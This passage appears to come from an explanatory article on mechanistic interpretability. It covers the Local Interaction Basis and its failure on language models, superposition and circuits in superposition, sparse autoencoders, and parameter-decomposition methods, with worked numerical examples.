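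Repeating both steps from the input layer to the output layer gives a graph with at least one missing interaction for every parameter that these two kinds of degeneracy make redundant. The right coordinates can therefore reveal sparsity that is not visible in the neuron basis. However, the sketch requires exact dependence and exact synchronization, which real networks only approximate. Bushnaq and colleagues also consider the procedure too cumbersome to use in practice, and it guarantees little sparsity in a network that has few degeneracies of these two kinds.

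### Why training might favour modules

Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that modular networks have more degeneracy than less modular ones. The argument depends on whether free directions interfere with each other.

Suppose a network has three parameters and its loss is w₁². The loss is zero whenever w₁ is zero, and w₂ and w₃ can vary independently, so the settings with zero loss form a plane. If a network instead has two parameters and its loss is w₁²w₂², the loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so these settings form a cross. Starting with both at zero, we can move either parameter to 5 without changing the loss, but moving both to 5 raises it to 625.

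Each network seems to have two free directions. They lower the effective parameter count from 3 to 1 in the first network, but only from 2 to 1 in the second. Curvature would not reveal this difference, because all the second derivatives of w₁²w₂² are zero at the centre of the cross.

In a network made of two modules with separate inputs, separate outputs and no connection between them, a change inside one module that leaves its output the same can't affect the other. These changes are free directions, and because those in different modules don't interfere, their numbers add up. If the second module instead depends on a value v inside the first, some changes that used to be harmless now alter v and affect the second module. Only changes that leave v alone are certain not to interfere, and every further value that the second module uses adds another restriction. Networks whose modules interact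 weakly should therefore have more free directions, and so a lower effective parameter count.

A Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible parameter setting by how well it predicts the data, gives more weight to solutions with few effective parameters. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the advantage of one solution over another with a similar loss is roughly the difference in λ times log n, where n is the number of training examples. If one solution has two fewer effective parameters, its λ is lower by 1 and the odds in its favour grow in proportion to n, so even this small difference would be decisive with a million examples.

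The theory also suggests how to weigh connections of different strengths. In a rough model, a connection of strength w between modules removes freedom in proportion to 1 − 2 log w / log ε, for w between √ε and 1. With ε = 0.0001, a connection of strength 1 counts fully, one of 0.1 counts as a half, and one of 0.01 or less doesn't count. Two connections of strength 0.1 then remove as much freedom as one of strength 1, whereas the normalized cut adds the raw weights, giving 0.2. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore propose looking for the division into modules that minimizes the sum of the logarithms of the strengths between them. They present this as a starting guess, since it assumes that the restrictions are independent.

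The conclusion that modular networks have a lower count holds only if all else is equal. The calculation keeps the connections between modules fixed, so it ignores free directions that change those connections, and tangled networks might have many of these. There may also be far more tangled solutions than modular ones, or no modular solution with a low loss. Bushnaq and colleagues know of no compelling reason why tangled networks would have a compensating advantage, but they haven't ruled one out.

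Actual training also differs from Bayesian learning, because it adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it "a central open question" whether singular learning theory predicts which solutions this process selects. The argument gives a reason to expect some pressure towards modules, but it doesn't show whether that pressure is strong enough to notice.

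### The Local Interaction Basis, step by step

The exact procedure in the proof sketch is impractical, so Bushnaq and colleagues designed the Interaction Basis, which targets linearly dependent activations and gradients and can tolerate approximate dependence. If someone applies any invertible linear map to a layer and compensates in the next weights, the method still finds the same axes, though some may be flipped. The exception is when several directions are exactly equally important. We would expect this property of a network's own basis, but it doesn't make a basis the true one, because different methods can have it and still produce different bases.

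*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tested a variant that requires less computation. The original version selects each layer's axes by their effect on the network's final output, while the local version uses their effect on the next layer. The local version assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions.

The method begins with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique for finding the directions in which the activations vary most. Bushnaq and colleagues subtract the average activation, rotate to the principal components, drop directions with almost no variation and rescale the rest to have equal variance. After this, every rotation leaves the activations uncorrelated, so the next step can choose a rotation without undoing this step.

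That step works backwards from the last layer. For every training input x, it computes the Jacobian J(x) of the next layer's features with respect to the current layer's coordinates. It then averages the products:

M = (1/n) Σ J(x)ᵀJ(x).

The eigenvectors of M are the new axes. They are also the right singular vectors of the matrix made by stacking all the Jacobians vertically. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the next layer responds to movement along its eigenvector. The method drops axes with eigenvalues near zero and scales each of the others by the square root of its eigenvalue, so that important features get large values.

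The two-neuron layer shows how this works. Suppose that a and b are uncorrelated with variance 1, and that the next layer computes 3a and b. Then

M = [5 4; 4 5],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its eigenvectors are (1/√2, 1/√2) and (1/√2, −1/√2), with eigenvalues 9 and 1. These are exactly the directions of a and b. But if the next layer used a and b equally, M would be the identity matrix, every direction would be an eigenvector and the method could not find the two quantities.

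Next, Bushnaq and colleagues build an interaction graph, whose nodes are features and whose edges show how strongly one affects another in the next layer. They measure the effect of feature j on feature i with integrated gradients:

Aᵢⱼ(x) = fⱼ(x) ∫₀¹ ∂Fᵢ/∂zⱼ dα, with the derivative taken at z = αf(x).

To measure the contribution of feature j to feature i, one scales all the activations up from zero to their actual values and adds up the part of the change in feature i that comes from feature j. If feature i is the product of two features with values 2 and 3, each contributes 3 of the total of 6. The strength of an edge is the root mean square of these contributions over the data, because positive and negative effects would cancel in a plain average.

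To test whether the interactions are sparse, the team removes edges, starting with the weakest, until the network's performance falls below a chosen level. Removing the edge from feature j to feature i means computing i as if j were zero, while all the other features still receive j's true value. A basis that needs fewer edges has sparser interactions.

The last step is to search for modules with the Leiden algorithm, a fast method for dividing a graph into groups with a high Q. It uses the logarithms of the edge strengths, in line with the theory. The team would have preferred to count how many nodes must be removed to separate two modules, but this required too much computation. They describe their modularity analysis as a first proof of concept.

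### Results on small networks

PCA alone was the baseline in every test. The first test used five small transformers that had learned to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 112 + 3 gives 2. Earlier research had shown that such networks represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, and that different frequencies should interact little. Researchers therefore know roughly what the right answer looks like, which makes the task a good test.

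The Local Interaction Basis was better than PCA at leaving out irrelevant directions. In the middle layer, 14 PCA features across the five networks seemed to have no effect on later layers, compared with three for the Local Interaction Basis. It was no better at isolating frequencies. Among each network's most important features, the new basis had 74 that were at least 90% a single wave and PCA had 68, but the new basis led only because of one network, and in the other four PCA had 63 to its 61.

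Interactions across attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text, were sparser in the new basis for all five networks, but interactions across the fully connected block were sparser for only three. In one network, which Bushnaq and colleagues selected because it worked particularly well, the modules largely matched the main frequencies after some tuning. The match was less clear in the other networks, and the team concluded that their modularity algorithm was not reliable.

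The results were better on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The team trained five networks with two hidden layers of 60 neurons each. The networks were only 46.6% to 48.4% accurate, but they needed fewer edges in the new basis than in PCA in every layer. The network that the team examined most closely needed just 25 edges between each pair of layers to keep its accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original, compared with 3,600 possible connections between the neurons of its two hidden layers.

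In each layer, a single direction accounted for almost all of the distinction between animals and vehicles. In the last layer, a random picture from one category scored above a random picture from the other 93.2% of the time along this direction, compared with 94.6% for the whole network. PCA spread the distinction over several directions.

The animal or vehicle label explained only 54% of the variation along the direction, so the team checked whether the rest was noise. They replaced each picture's value with the average for its true category, and the network's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This is good evidence that later layers use the direction to tell animals from vehicles. It doesn't fully rule out a second function, because the replacement also gave the network the right answer to part of its task, and the gain from that could have hidden a small loss elsewhere.

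### Results on language models

The team then tried two language models. Tinystories-1M has about a million parameters and writes simple stories, and GPT2-small has 85 million.

| Network | Edges needed, compared with PCA | Features and modules |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Fewer across attention in 5 of 5 networks, and across the fully connected block in 3 of 5 | Frequencies no purer than with PCA; clear modules in one selected network |
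| CIFAR-10 | Fewer in every layer of all 5 networks | One direction per layer separates animals from vehicles |
| Tinystories-1M | Fewer in every attention layer and fully connected block | No modules |
| GPT2-small | Slightly fewer in some layers, with noisy results | Four features for position in the text; most others unreadable; no modules |

In GPT2-small, a word's position in the text explained about 97% of the variation in the four most important directions. The team could interpret little beyond these. One direction responded most strongly to the beginnings of surnames and brand names, but also to words that didn't fit this pattern. PCA gave very similar results, so the second rotation, the new part of the method, did not make the features easier to understand.

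The interactions also stayed dense. In either basis, the team could remove 80% to 95% of the edges in GPT2-small before the loss rose by 0.1, which they consider a fairly large increase. If 768 features connect to 768 others, even 5% of the possible edges is almost 30,000. Apollo Research concluded that the method "does not help us understand the networks" when applied to language models.

### What the failure shows

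Bushnaq and colleagues suspect they were wrong to assume that a layer has no more features than dimensions. A layer of GPT2-small's residual stream has 768 dimensions. If it represented 10,000 features, the method would still return at most 768 directions, and most of them would have to be mixtures of features. Each mixture would take part in many unrelated computations, so we would expect dense interactions and uninterpretable directions even if the network were perfectly modular. The team had deliberately left out superposition, to start with the simplest version of the theory and to try a different approach from other researchers.

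The negative result fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because the method also depended on other assumptions. Bushnaq and colleagues had not proved that the singular vectors give the sparsest interactions over a whole dataset, and they had assumed that linear dependence among activations and gradients was the main source of degeneracy. Most importantly, the method isolated the frequencies no better than PCA in the modular addition networks, where the features plausibly do fit into the available dimensions. A flaw in the method could therefore account for part of the failure on language models.

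Two other explanations look weaker. The team computed the Jacobians for GPT2-small on about 512,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 10 million for Tinystories-1M, and more data might have made the interactions sparser. But they judged that even raising the share of removable edges from 80% to 90% would not have made the model understandable. Another researcher suggested that gradients can miss strong effects in attention, where a component that is already fully on hardly reacts to small changes. Measuring gradients along a whole path from a baseline, which should catch many such effects, gave similar results.

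So the experiments count against the strong version of this view, in which a language model's layers have a readable basis with no more directions than dimensions, and a fairly simple calculation can find it. Rotated axes may still reveal larger parts, as Saha and colleagues found in their 2026 experiments on subspaces.

Researchers have since reused parts of the approach without its central assumption. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) keeps Baker's goal of a sparse Jacobian but describes the activations with more directions than they have dimensions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) looks for degenerate directions in weight space, including some that are degenerate only for certain inputs. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) uses the eigenvectors of a matrix like M to rank directions by their effect on the output.

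Researchers also still use rotation in a different form. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) rotate the weights of a single neuron towards directions that strongly promote or suppress a small set of words. They repeat the search 50 times for each weight vector, so one neuron can yield dozens of directions.

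## The view that features outnumber dimensions

Elhage and colleagues point out that language models store facts about people whose names make up fewer than one in a million words of text. A dimension reserved for one such person would be unused almost all the time. According to the superposition hypothesis, training instead packs many rare features into the same dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly. This would help explain why the Local Interaction Basis failed on language models.

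### The 2022 toy model

Elhage and colleagues tested whether a trained network would really do this, using a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input is a list of n numbers that stand for features. Each number is zero with probability S, known as the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes this list into a layer with only m dimensions, where m is less than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

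h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction wᵢ that represents feature i. To rebuild the feature, the network takes the dot product of h with the same direction, adds a constant and applies the ReLU. Training minimizes the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs.

In one experiment, a model had five dimensions in which to represent 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without a ReLU, the model kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, much as PCA would. The model with a ReLU did the same when every feature was always active, but began to store more than five as the features became rarer. The less important features started to overlap first.

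The trade-off is between the benefit of storing another feature and the interference it causes. If feature j is active, it adds xⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ) to the reading of feature i. In a linear network, the harm from this error is always at least as great as the benefit of the extra feature. A ReLU changes this balance by setting negative readings to zero, so negative interference does no harm when feature i is absent. A negative constant b can also cancel small positive interference, although it lowers the readings of features that are present.

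### A sharp transition

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store one feature and drop the other. Or it can store h = x₁ − x₂ and read the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), which works unless both are active at once.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), compares dropping one of two features with having both share a dimension, when each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Dropping a feature gives an average squared error of p. Sharing the dimension gives 2p², because both features are active with probability p², and both readings are then wrong by 1. Sharing is better whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.05 for dropping and 0.005 for sharing.

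Elhage and colleagues trained networks on a similar problem while varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The networks dropped the second feature, represented both features in the one dimension, or used the dimension for the second feature alone. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, which they call a phase change. They calculated a loss curve for each arrangement and found that the best arrangement switches abruptly where two curves cross. This could explain why some neurons in a network respond to one thing and others to many.

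With more dimensions, the feature directions formed pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these shapes are partly a quirk of the toy model, but are more confident that superposition occurs in real networks.

### Three features in two dimensions

The triangle is the simplest case that no choice of axes can untangle. Take three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

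w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The dot product of any two of the three vectors is −1/2, so an active feature lowers the readings of the other two by half its own value. The table shows the results for b = 0.

| Feature values | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
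| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered exactly, whatever its value. Two active features are recovered with distortion, and the weaker one may vanish. If all three are equally active, the activation vector is zero, the same as when nothing is active, so no method could recover them. Such overlaps are rare if each feature is rarely active. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in about three inputs out of 10,000.

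No invertible linear map gives each feature its own coordinate. The three directions add up to zero, and any linear map preserves this. If the map sends w₁ to (1, 0) and w₂ to (0, 1), it must send w₃ to (−1, −1), which is nonzero in both coordinates. A rotation can line up an axis with only one of the three directions, because its axes are at right angles and no two of the directions are.

Ablation doesn't separate the features cleanly either. Suppose only feature 2 is active, with a value of 1. Removing the part of the activation along w₁ lowers the reading of feature 2 to 0.75. If the directions overlap enough, even someone who knew the true directions could fail to find a double dissociation by removing them one at a time.

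### A dictionary instead of a basis

The three directions form an overcomplete dictionary, which means there are more directions than dimensions. The set is not a basis, though people often call it an overcomplete basis, because a basis gives only one way to write each vector. In the triangle, the feature values (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) produce the same activation vector. Choosing between them requires a further assumption, such as that few features are active at once.

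Baker's rotations and the Local Interaction Basis both return at most one direction per dimension. If features outnumber dimensions, neither method could find all the features, however well its search worked. The network may still have a correct set of units, but finding it would be a different mathematical problem from finding a basis.

Rotations might still help with narrow data. Elhage and colleagues trained a network on two sets of features, with the features in each set always appearing together, and found that the directions within a set were nearly at right angles. An analyst who looked at only one set could use PCA or a similar method to find those directions. Elhage and colleagues warn that such local bases are not enough for claims about safety, which have to hold for all inputs.

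### Dog heads and car fronts

In the 2022 discussion of Baker's proposal, a critic argued that under superposition there would be no basis to find by rotation. Bushnaq disagreed. If dog heads and car fronts never appear in the same training picture and a network uses one feature for both, he thought, the network still has a basis, but one that doesn't match human concepts. For that network the two were "the same thing", and it would fail on pictures that contained both. He expected more general AI systems to separate such concepts, much as a person can imagine a car on the moon even though cars are normally on roads.

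The critic replied that a network can still tell apart two features in one dimension if a later layer can rebuild each one when it occurs alone. Bushnaq asked how this was possible with a single number that went up for both dog heads and car fronts. Another participant pointed out that the number could instead be large and positive for one and large and negative for the other, so that its sign identifies the feature and its size gives the feature's value.

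Bushnaq accepted the point, but not the conclusion that the network must have two features. He now described the number as a single concept with no short human name, and noted that one number can carry a lot of information. This is possible in general. For example, a direction that tracks the entropy of a gas would respond both to heating and to mixing two gases, and someone who had never studied thermodynamics might call it polysemantic.

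Bushnaq used "basis" to mean the elementary units of the network's computation, while the critic used it to mean the set of features the network distinguishes, which could be exponentially larger than the number of neurons. The one-dimensional case has one coordinate and two features, so both can be right about their own question.

One way to test the dog-and-car case is to look at later layers. If some of them respond to dog heads and others to car fronts, the network uses two features. If every later layer treats the number the same way whatever its sign, it is hard to see why it should count as two features. Failure on pictures with both objects would not show that there is only one feature, because the triangle also fails when its features occur together.

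### Modules that share neurons

Superposition would also change what a module looks like. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a dense network may noisily simulate a much larger one, in which every feature has its own neuron and most connections are missing. The larger network could be modular even if the neurons of the real one don't divide into modules.

A network with more features than dimensions must compute with overlapping features as well as store them. Elhage and colleagues trained a layer of 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 numbers. The obvious method uses two neurons per number, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle only 20 numbers. When the inputs were sparse enough, the trained network shared neurons among features and handled more features than it had neurons, with some loss of accuracy.

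Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how a layer could check whether both features are present for every pair in a long list of yes-or-no features. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it turns on only if at least two of them are present. The average activation of the neurons connected to both features in a pair indicates whether both are present. Other features sometimes turn these neurons on too, but when few features are present, the resulting errors mostly average out.

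This result applies to very large networks. Shi and colleagues note that one of the widths in the theory grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features, which is about 25 billion for a million features. Training may also produce circuits that differ from those in the theory. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studied a toy version of the same task and found dense circuits, whereas the theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights.

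#### Circuits in superposition

In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) extended the idea from single logical operations to whole networks. They asked how many small networks, or circuits, fit into one large network if only a few are active on any given input. Each neuron of a small circuit is copied onto several neurons of the large network, and each large neuron serves many circuits. Averaging over the copies recovers the right value even if another circuit disturbs some of them.

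Their calculation for several layers turned out to be wrong, because the errors grew too fast. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, repaired it with a slightly different construction, in which neurons of two different circuits never share more than one large neuron. Apart from constants and logarithms, the greatest number of circuits is

T ≈ D²/(z²d²),

where D is the width of the large network, d is the width of each circuit and z is the number of circuits active at once.

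For example, a network 1,000 neurons wide could hold 100 circuits of width 10 if each had its own neurons. With superposition, the formula gives 10,000 circuits if only one is active at a time. With three active it gives about 1,100, and with ten active it gives 100, the same number as without superposition.

The limit depends on D² because a layer has D² weights and each circuit needs d² of its own. Storing features without computing on them is much easier, and the number that fit grows exponentially with D. Computation is harder because the weights of an inactive circuit stay in the network. Active circuits leak small signals into inactive ones, and these signals can leak back as noise one layer later. The construction therefore needs inactive circuits to suppress small inputs. This error first appears in the second layer, so one-layer toy models can't show how a network would handle it.

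In this construction the circuits are nearly ideal modules, because each performs its own computation and affects the others only through noise. But in the example with 10,000 circuits, every neuron takes part in more than 100 of them, and together the circuits have as many weights as the whole layer. Clustering the neurons would not separate the circuits, and neither would rotating them, because 100,000 circuit neurons share 1,000 dimensions.

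Bushnaq and Mendel designed their construction to make proofs easy, and they doubt that real networks work exactly like it. They also don't know whether real data is sparse in the way that would make such circuits worth learning. But their result shows that a network without visible modules may still perform modular computation.

#### Sixty-four circuits in layers of width 21

*Ping Pong Computation in Superposition* gives a version with no errors if exactly one circuit is active. It divides the layer into blocks of d neurons and assigns each circuit a pair of blocks, i and j. The input starts in block i, and extra neurons carry labels for i and j. In the next layer, the label for j puts a large negative bias on every block except j, so the others output zero. The weights from block i to block j then carry out the first step of the circuit. Later steps alternate between the two blocks, starting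 with j to i. In a test with one layer, 16,384 circuits of width 8 fitted into a network of width 1,280, which could hold only 160 if each circuit had its own neurons.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a small case in which 64 circuits fit into layers of width 21. Each circuit is a rank-one matrix vuᵀ, which reads the input along one direction, u, and writes the result along another, v. The circuits come in groups of eight that share the neurons they start from or the neurons they write to. If eight circuits read along the same u, their sum is

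v₁uᵀ + … + v₈uᵀ = (v₁ + … + v₈)uᵀ,

which is again a rank-one matrix. Someone who splits the weights into rank-one pieces might therefore stop at eight pieces and never discover that there are 64 circuits.

A weakness of the ping-pong construction is that the input has to specify which circuit to run. Real language models may do something similar, though. *Rotations in Superposition* cites evidence that they have features for whether they recognize a name, and that these features control whether the model looks up facts about it.

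### Sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues saw two basic ways to deal with superposition. One is to train networks that have less of it, for example by penalizing activity in the hidden layer. The other is to find the overlapping directions in an ordinary network after training. Sparse autoencoders are the most common tool for this.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network trained on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

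fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ), ĥ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

The encoder, on the left, decides how active each feature is. The decoder, on the right, adds up the feature directions dᵢ in those amounts. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, training minimizes the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes activity. Without the length ‖dᵢ‖ in the second term, the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the activities tiny and the directions very long.

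In the triangle, the feature values (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) rebuild the same vector, but their penalties are λ and 2.5λ, so the penalty selects the first, sparser answer. The penalty also makes the value the autoencoder computes slightly too small. When one feature of size t is active, the loss is lowest at t − λ/2.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features in each SAE were active on a token, and these explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, including in pictures, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. Strengthening or suppressing features changed the model's behaviour in ways that fitted their apparent meanings.

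This is what we would expect if the layer contained far more features than dimensions, and no rotation could have produced such a list. The researchers chose the sizes of the dictionaries, though. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest never became active. That leaves roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million features in use, so the count rose with the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues say that their list is incomplete and that they lack a rigorous way to check whether the features capture the model's computation. Separate tests are needed to determine whether the features are the network's own units.

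SAEs also make it possible to estimate how much superposition a layer contains. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activity and define the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Four equally active features count as four, but if one of them has 70% of the activity, they count as about 2.6. Dividing this count, F, by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. This ratio was at most 1 in networks that had learned algorithmic tasks, probably because the inputs to these tasks are not sparse. This supports the suspicion that superposition can't explain why the Local Interaction Basis did no better than PCA at isolating frequencies in modular addition. However, the accuracy of the estimate depends on the quality of the SAE used to compute it.

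### How wide a layer has to be

By 2026, Shi and colleagues had argued that the number of features a layer can hold depends on the decoder, the method used to read the features back. Suppose there are d possible features, at most k are active at once, and the decoder must work for every such combination. A single linear map then requires a layer width that grows almost as fast as k². Sparse optimization, which searches, separately for each input, for a small set of active features that would produce the observed vector, requires a width proportional to only k log(d/k).

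An SAE's encoder is a single linear map followed by a ReLU, so it does not do this search and may miss features that a more thorough method could find. Tests that use only a linear map can miss even more. With two rare features in one dimension, the best linear decoder explains half of each feature's variance, while a ReLU decoder explains almost all of it. A low score on a linear test is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

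Computing new features takes more width than storing them. Shi and colleagues discuss a proof by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit about networks that check whether both features in a pair are present. Storing the answers to N such checks takes a width proportional to log N. Computing them takes a width of at least about √(N log N) for a design that has a fixed number of layers and fixed precision and can be set up to compute any ordered list of N answers. This agrees with the D² limit on circuits in superposition. A network built for one particular task may need fewer neurons, because the lower bound applies to a design that must handle the whole family of tasks.

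### Does training find computation in superposition?

A well-known example of computation in superposition is now in doubt. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced a network that seemed to compute ReLU(x) for 100 separate inputs with only 50 neurons. Computing ReLU perfectly for 50 inputs and ignoring the rest would give an average loss of 0.0833 per input, and the trained network achieved a lower loss.

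Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another reason for the low loss. The network passed its inputs through a random embedding, which mixed them slightly. Its task was therefore equivalent to computing ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is the mixing matrix, and it could lower its loss by fitting Mx.

The advantage disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues removed M. A network trained with M also lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it without M, so the mixing did more than help training find a good solution. The advantage grew with the size of M up to a point, and the neurons mostly used the 50 directions in which M was strongest. These results are strong evidence that the mixing caused the advantage, although they could not fully explain how the network worked.

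In a follow-up, *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and got a different result by penalizing the fourth power of the errors instead of the square. This can change which solution the loss favours. An error of 1 on half the outputs and none on the others gives an average square of 0.50, while an error of 0.75 on every output gives 0.56, so squared error favours ignoring half the outputs. The average fourth powers are 0.50 and 0.32, which favours handling all of them imperfectly.

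Under the new loss, according to Shi and colleagues, each input used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. When the researchers moved the activation pattern of one input onto the neurons of another, the strongest output changed to match in every pair they tested. The way inputs share neurons resembles the random connections that Hänni and colleagues had proposed. So training can produce computation in superposition, at least in a one-layer network, but whether it does can depend on the loss.

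### Polysemantic neurons as evidence

A rotation alone can make neurons polysemantic, as the two-neuron layer showed. Shi and colleagues therefore count features as in superposition only if their directions overlap and a single decoder can recover them.

Neurons can also become polysemantic when there are enough of them for every feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which several features happened to share a neuron at the start of training, and a penalty on activity or added noise kept them there. Researchers can also see patterns that mean little. In one study, the inputs that most strongly activated random directions looked coherent about as often as those for actual neurons. Experiments with toy models establish that a shortage of dimensions can cause polysemantic neurons, but nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a large trained network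 this shortage causes.

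## The view that the parts lie in the weights

A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activations, which are the results of computation. A list of active features shows which properties a network has detected in an input, but not which weights compute those features or which weights use them next. The fourth view therefore divides up the weights. It holds that a network consists of mechanisms, pieces of the weights that add up to the whole, and that only a few of them matter on any one input.

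*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which a team based mainly at the AI company Goodfire published in May 2026, treats modularity as a precondition for this approach. The team assumes that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. A network that did would have no distinct parts doing different things on different inputs, so there would be nothing to separate. This is a weaker requirement than modularity usually implies, because the mechanisms used on one input may interact strongly with each other, as long as most of the others aren't used.

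Many weights probably have no effect on a given input. If some weights respond only to one direction in activation space, they contribute nothing when the activation vector has no component in that direction. Weights that lead into a ReLU neuron also have no effect when the neuron is off.

### Cutting up a matrix

The basic piece is a rank-one matrix uvᵀ, which multiplies u by the dot product of v and an activation vector x, giving (v·x)u. Every matrix is a sum of such pieces, but there are infinitely many ways to choose them.

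The two-neuron layer carries a car quantity a and a cat quantity b, which the next layer recovers with a matrix whose rows are (1/√2, 1/√2) and (1/√2, −1/√2). We can cut this matrix by neuron, so that one piece reads neuron 1 and the other reads neuron 2, or by quantity, so that one piece reads a and the other reads b. Both pairs add up to the same matrix.

Suppose a picture contains a car but no cat, so b = 0. Both neurons are active, so the first cut needs both pieces. The second cut, by quantity, needs only one, because the piece for b is zero. If cars and cats rarely appear together, cutting by quantity accounts for most pictures with a single piece, which is the reason to prefer it. If they always appeared together, both cuts would always need two pieces, and we could not choose between them on these grounds.

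These pieces differ from groups of neurons because one piece can involve every neuron in a layer, and one neuron can belong to many pieces. They also differ from feature directions because each piece describes a step in the computation, connecting a direction it reads to a direction it writes.

We can also split a matrix into more pieces than it has dimensions, which lets the method handle superposition. In the triangle of three features in two dimensions, we can use a separate piece to read each feature. When only feature 1 is active, the other two pieces still respond to the input, but the ReLU sets their negative readings to zero, so we can remove them, wholly or partly, without changing the output.

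### From attribution to random ablation

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. Each component covered all the network's weights. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate how important each component was, then ran the network again with only the k most important ones. Training pushed the components to reproduce the original output, add up to the original weights and have low rank.

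*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) lists several faults in this method. Each component takes up as much memory as the network, so 1,000 components of a network with 67 million weights would need 67 billion numbers. The user has to choose k in advance, although nobody knows how many mechanisms a real network uses at once. Even in toy networks, the method found the known mechanisms only for a narrow range of settings. Gradients are also often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

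Their replacement splits each matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. A piece of a 768 × 768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers to store, compared with 589,824 for the whole matrix. They measure a subcomponent's importance on an input by how much removing it would change the output, rather than by gradients. Small helper networks predict this importance, and training tests the predictions by removing random amounts of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks from the January paper and in two harder ones.

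Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, apply the method to one of the harder networks, which compresses five features into two dimensions, passes them through an identity matrix, and then expands them again. The method finds one subcomponent per feature in the first and last matrices, and two that are always active in the middle one. Many other pairs would add up to the same middle matrix, so only the sum of the two is meaningful, as when cars and cats always appear together.

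### Importance and masks

Adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, is the version that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applied to a whole language model. It writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ.

The remainder Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, so by definition the subcomponents and Δ add up exactly to the network's weights. Since Δ can have any rank, it could hide a lot of computation. The method therefore penalizes its size and requires that the network can always work without it.

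Each subcomponent also has a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, at each position in the text. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent at that position should leave the output unchanged, and a value of 1 means that it has to stay. A separate transformer predicts these values from the activations of the original model. Its dimensions imply roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It can also use the whole text, including the words after the position.

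So large a helper could cheat by finding, for each text, some combination of pieces that happens to give the right output. To prevent this, VPD uses the importance only as a lower limit. It multiplies each subcomponent by a mask,

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 is always fully on, while one with g = 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between. If g = 0.4 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.7. Ideally, the output would stay almost the same for every possible choice of r, for all subcomponents and positions at once. The remainder gets a mask too, with an importance fixed at 0.

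### Why the parts must be removable in any combination

It would be easier to require only that the network still works when we remove all the unimportant parts together. But if part A adds 5 to an output on some input and part B subtracts 5 from it, removing both leaves that output unchanged, even though removing either one alone would change it.

| Parts removed | Change in the output |
|---|---|
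| A and B | 0 |
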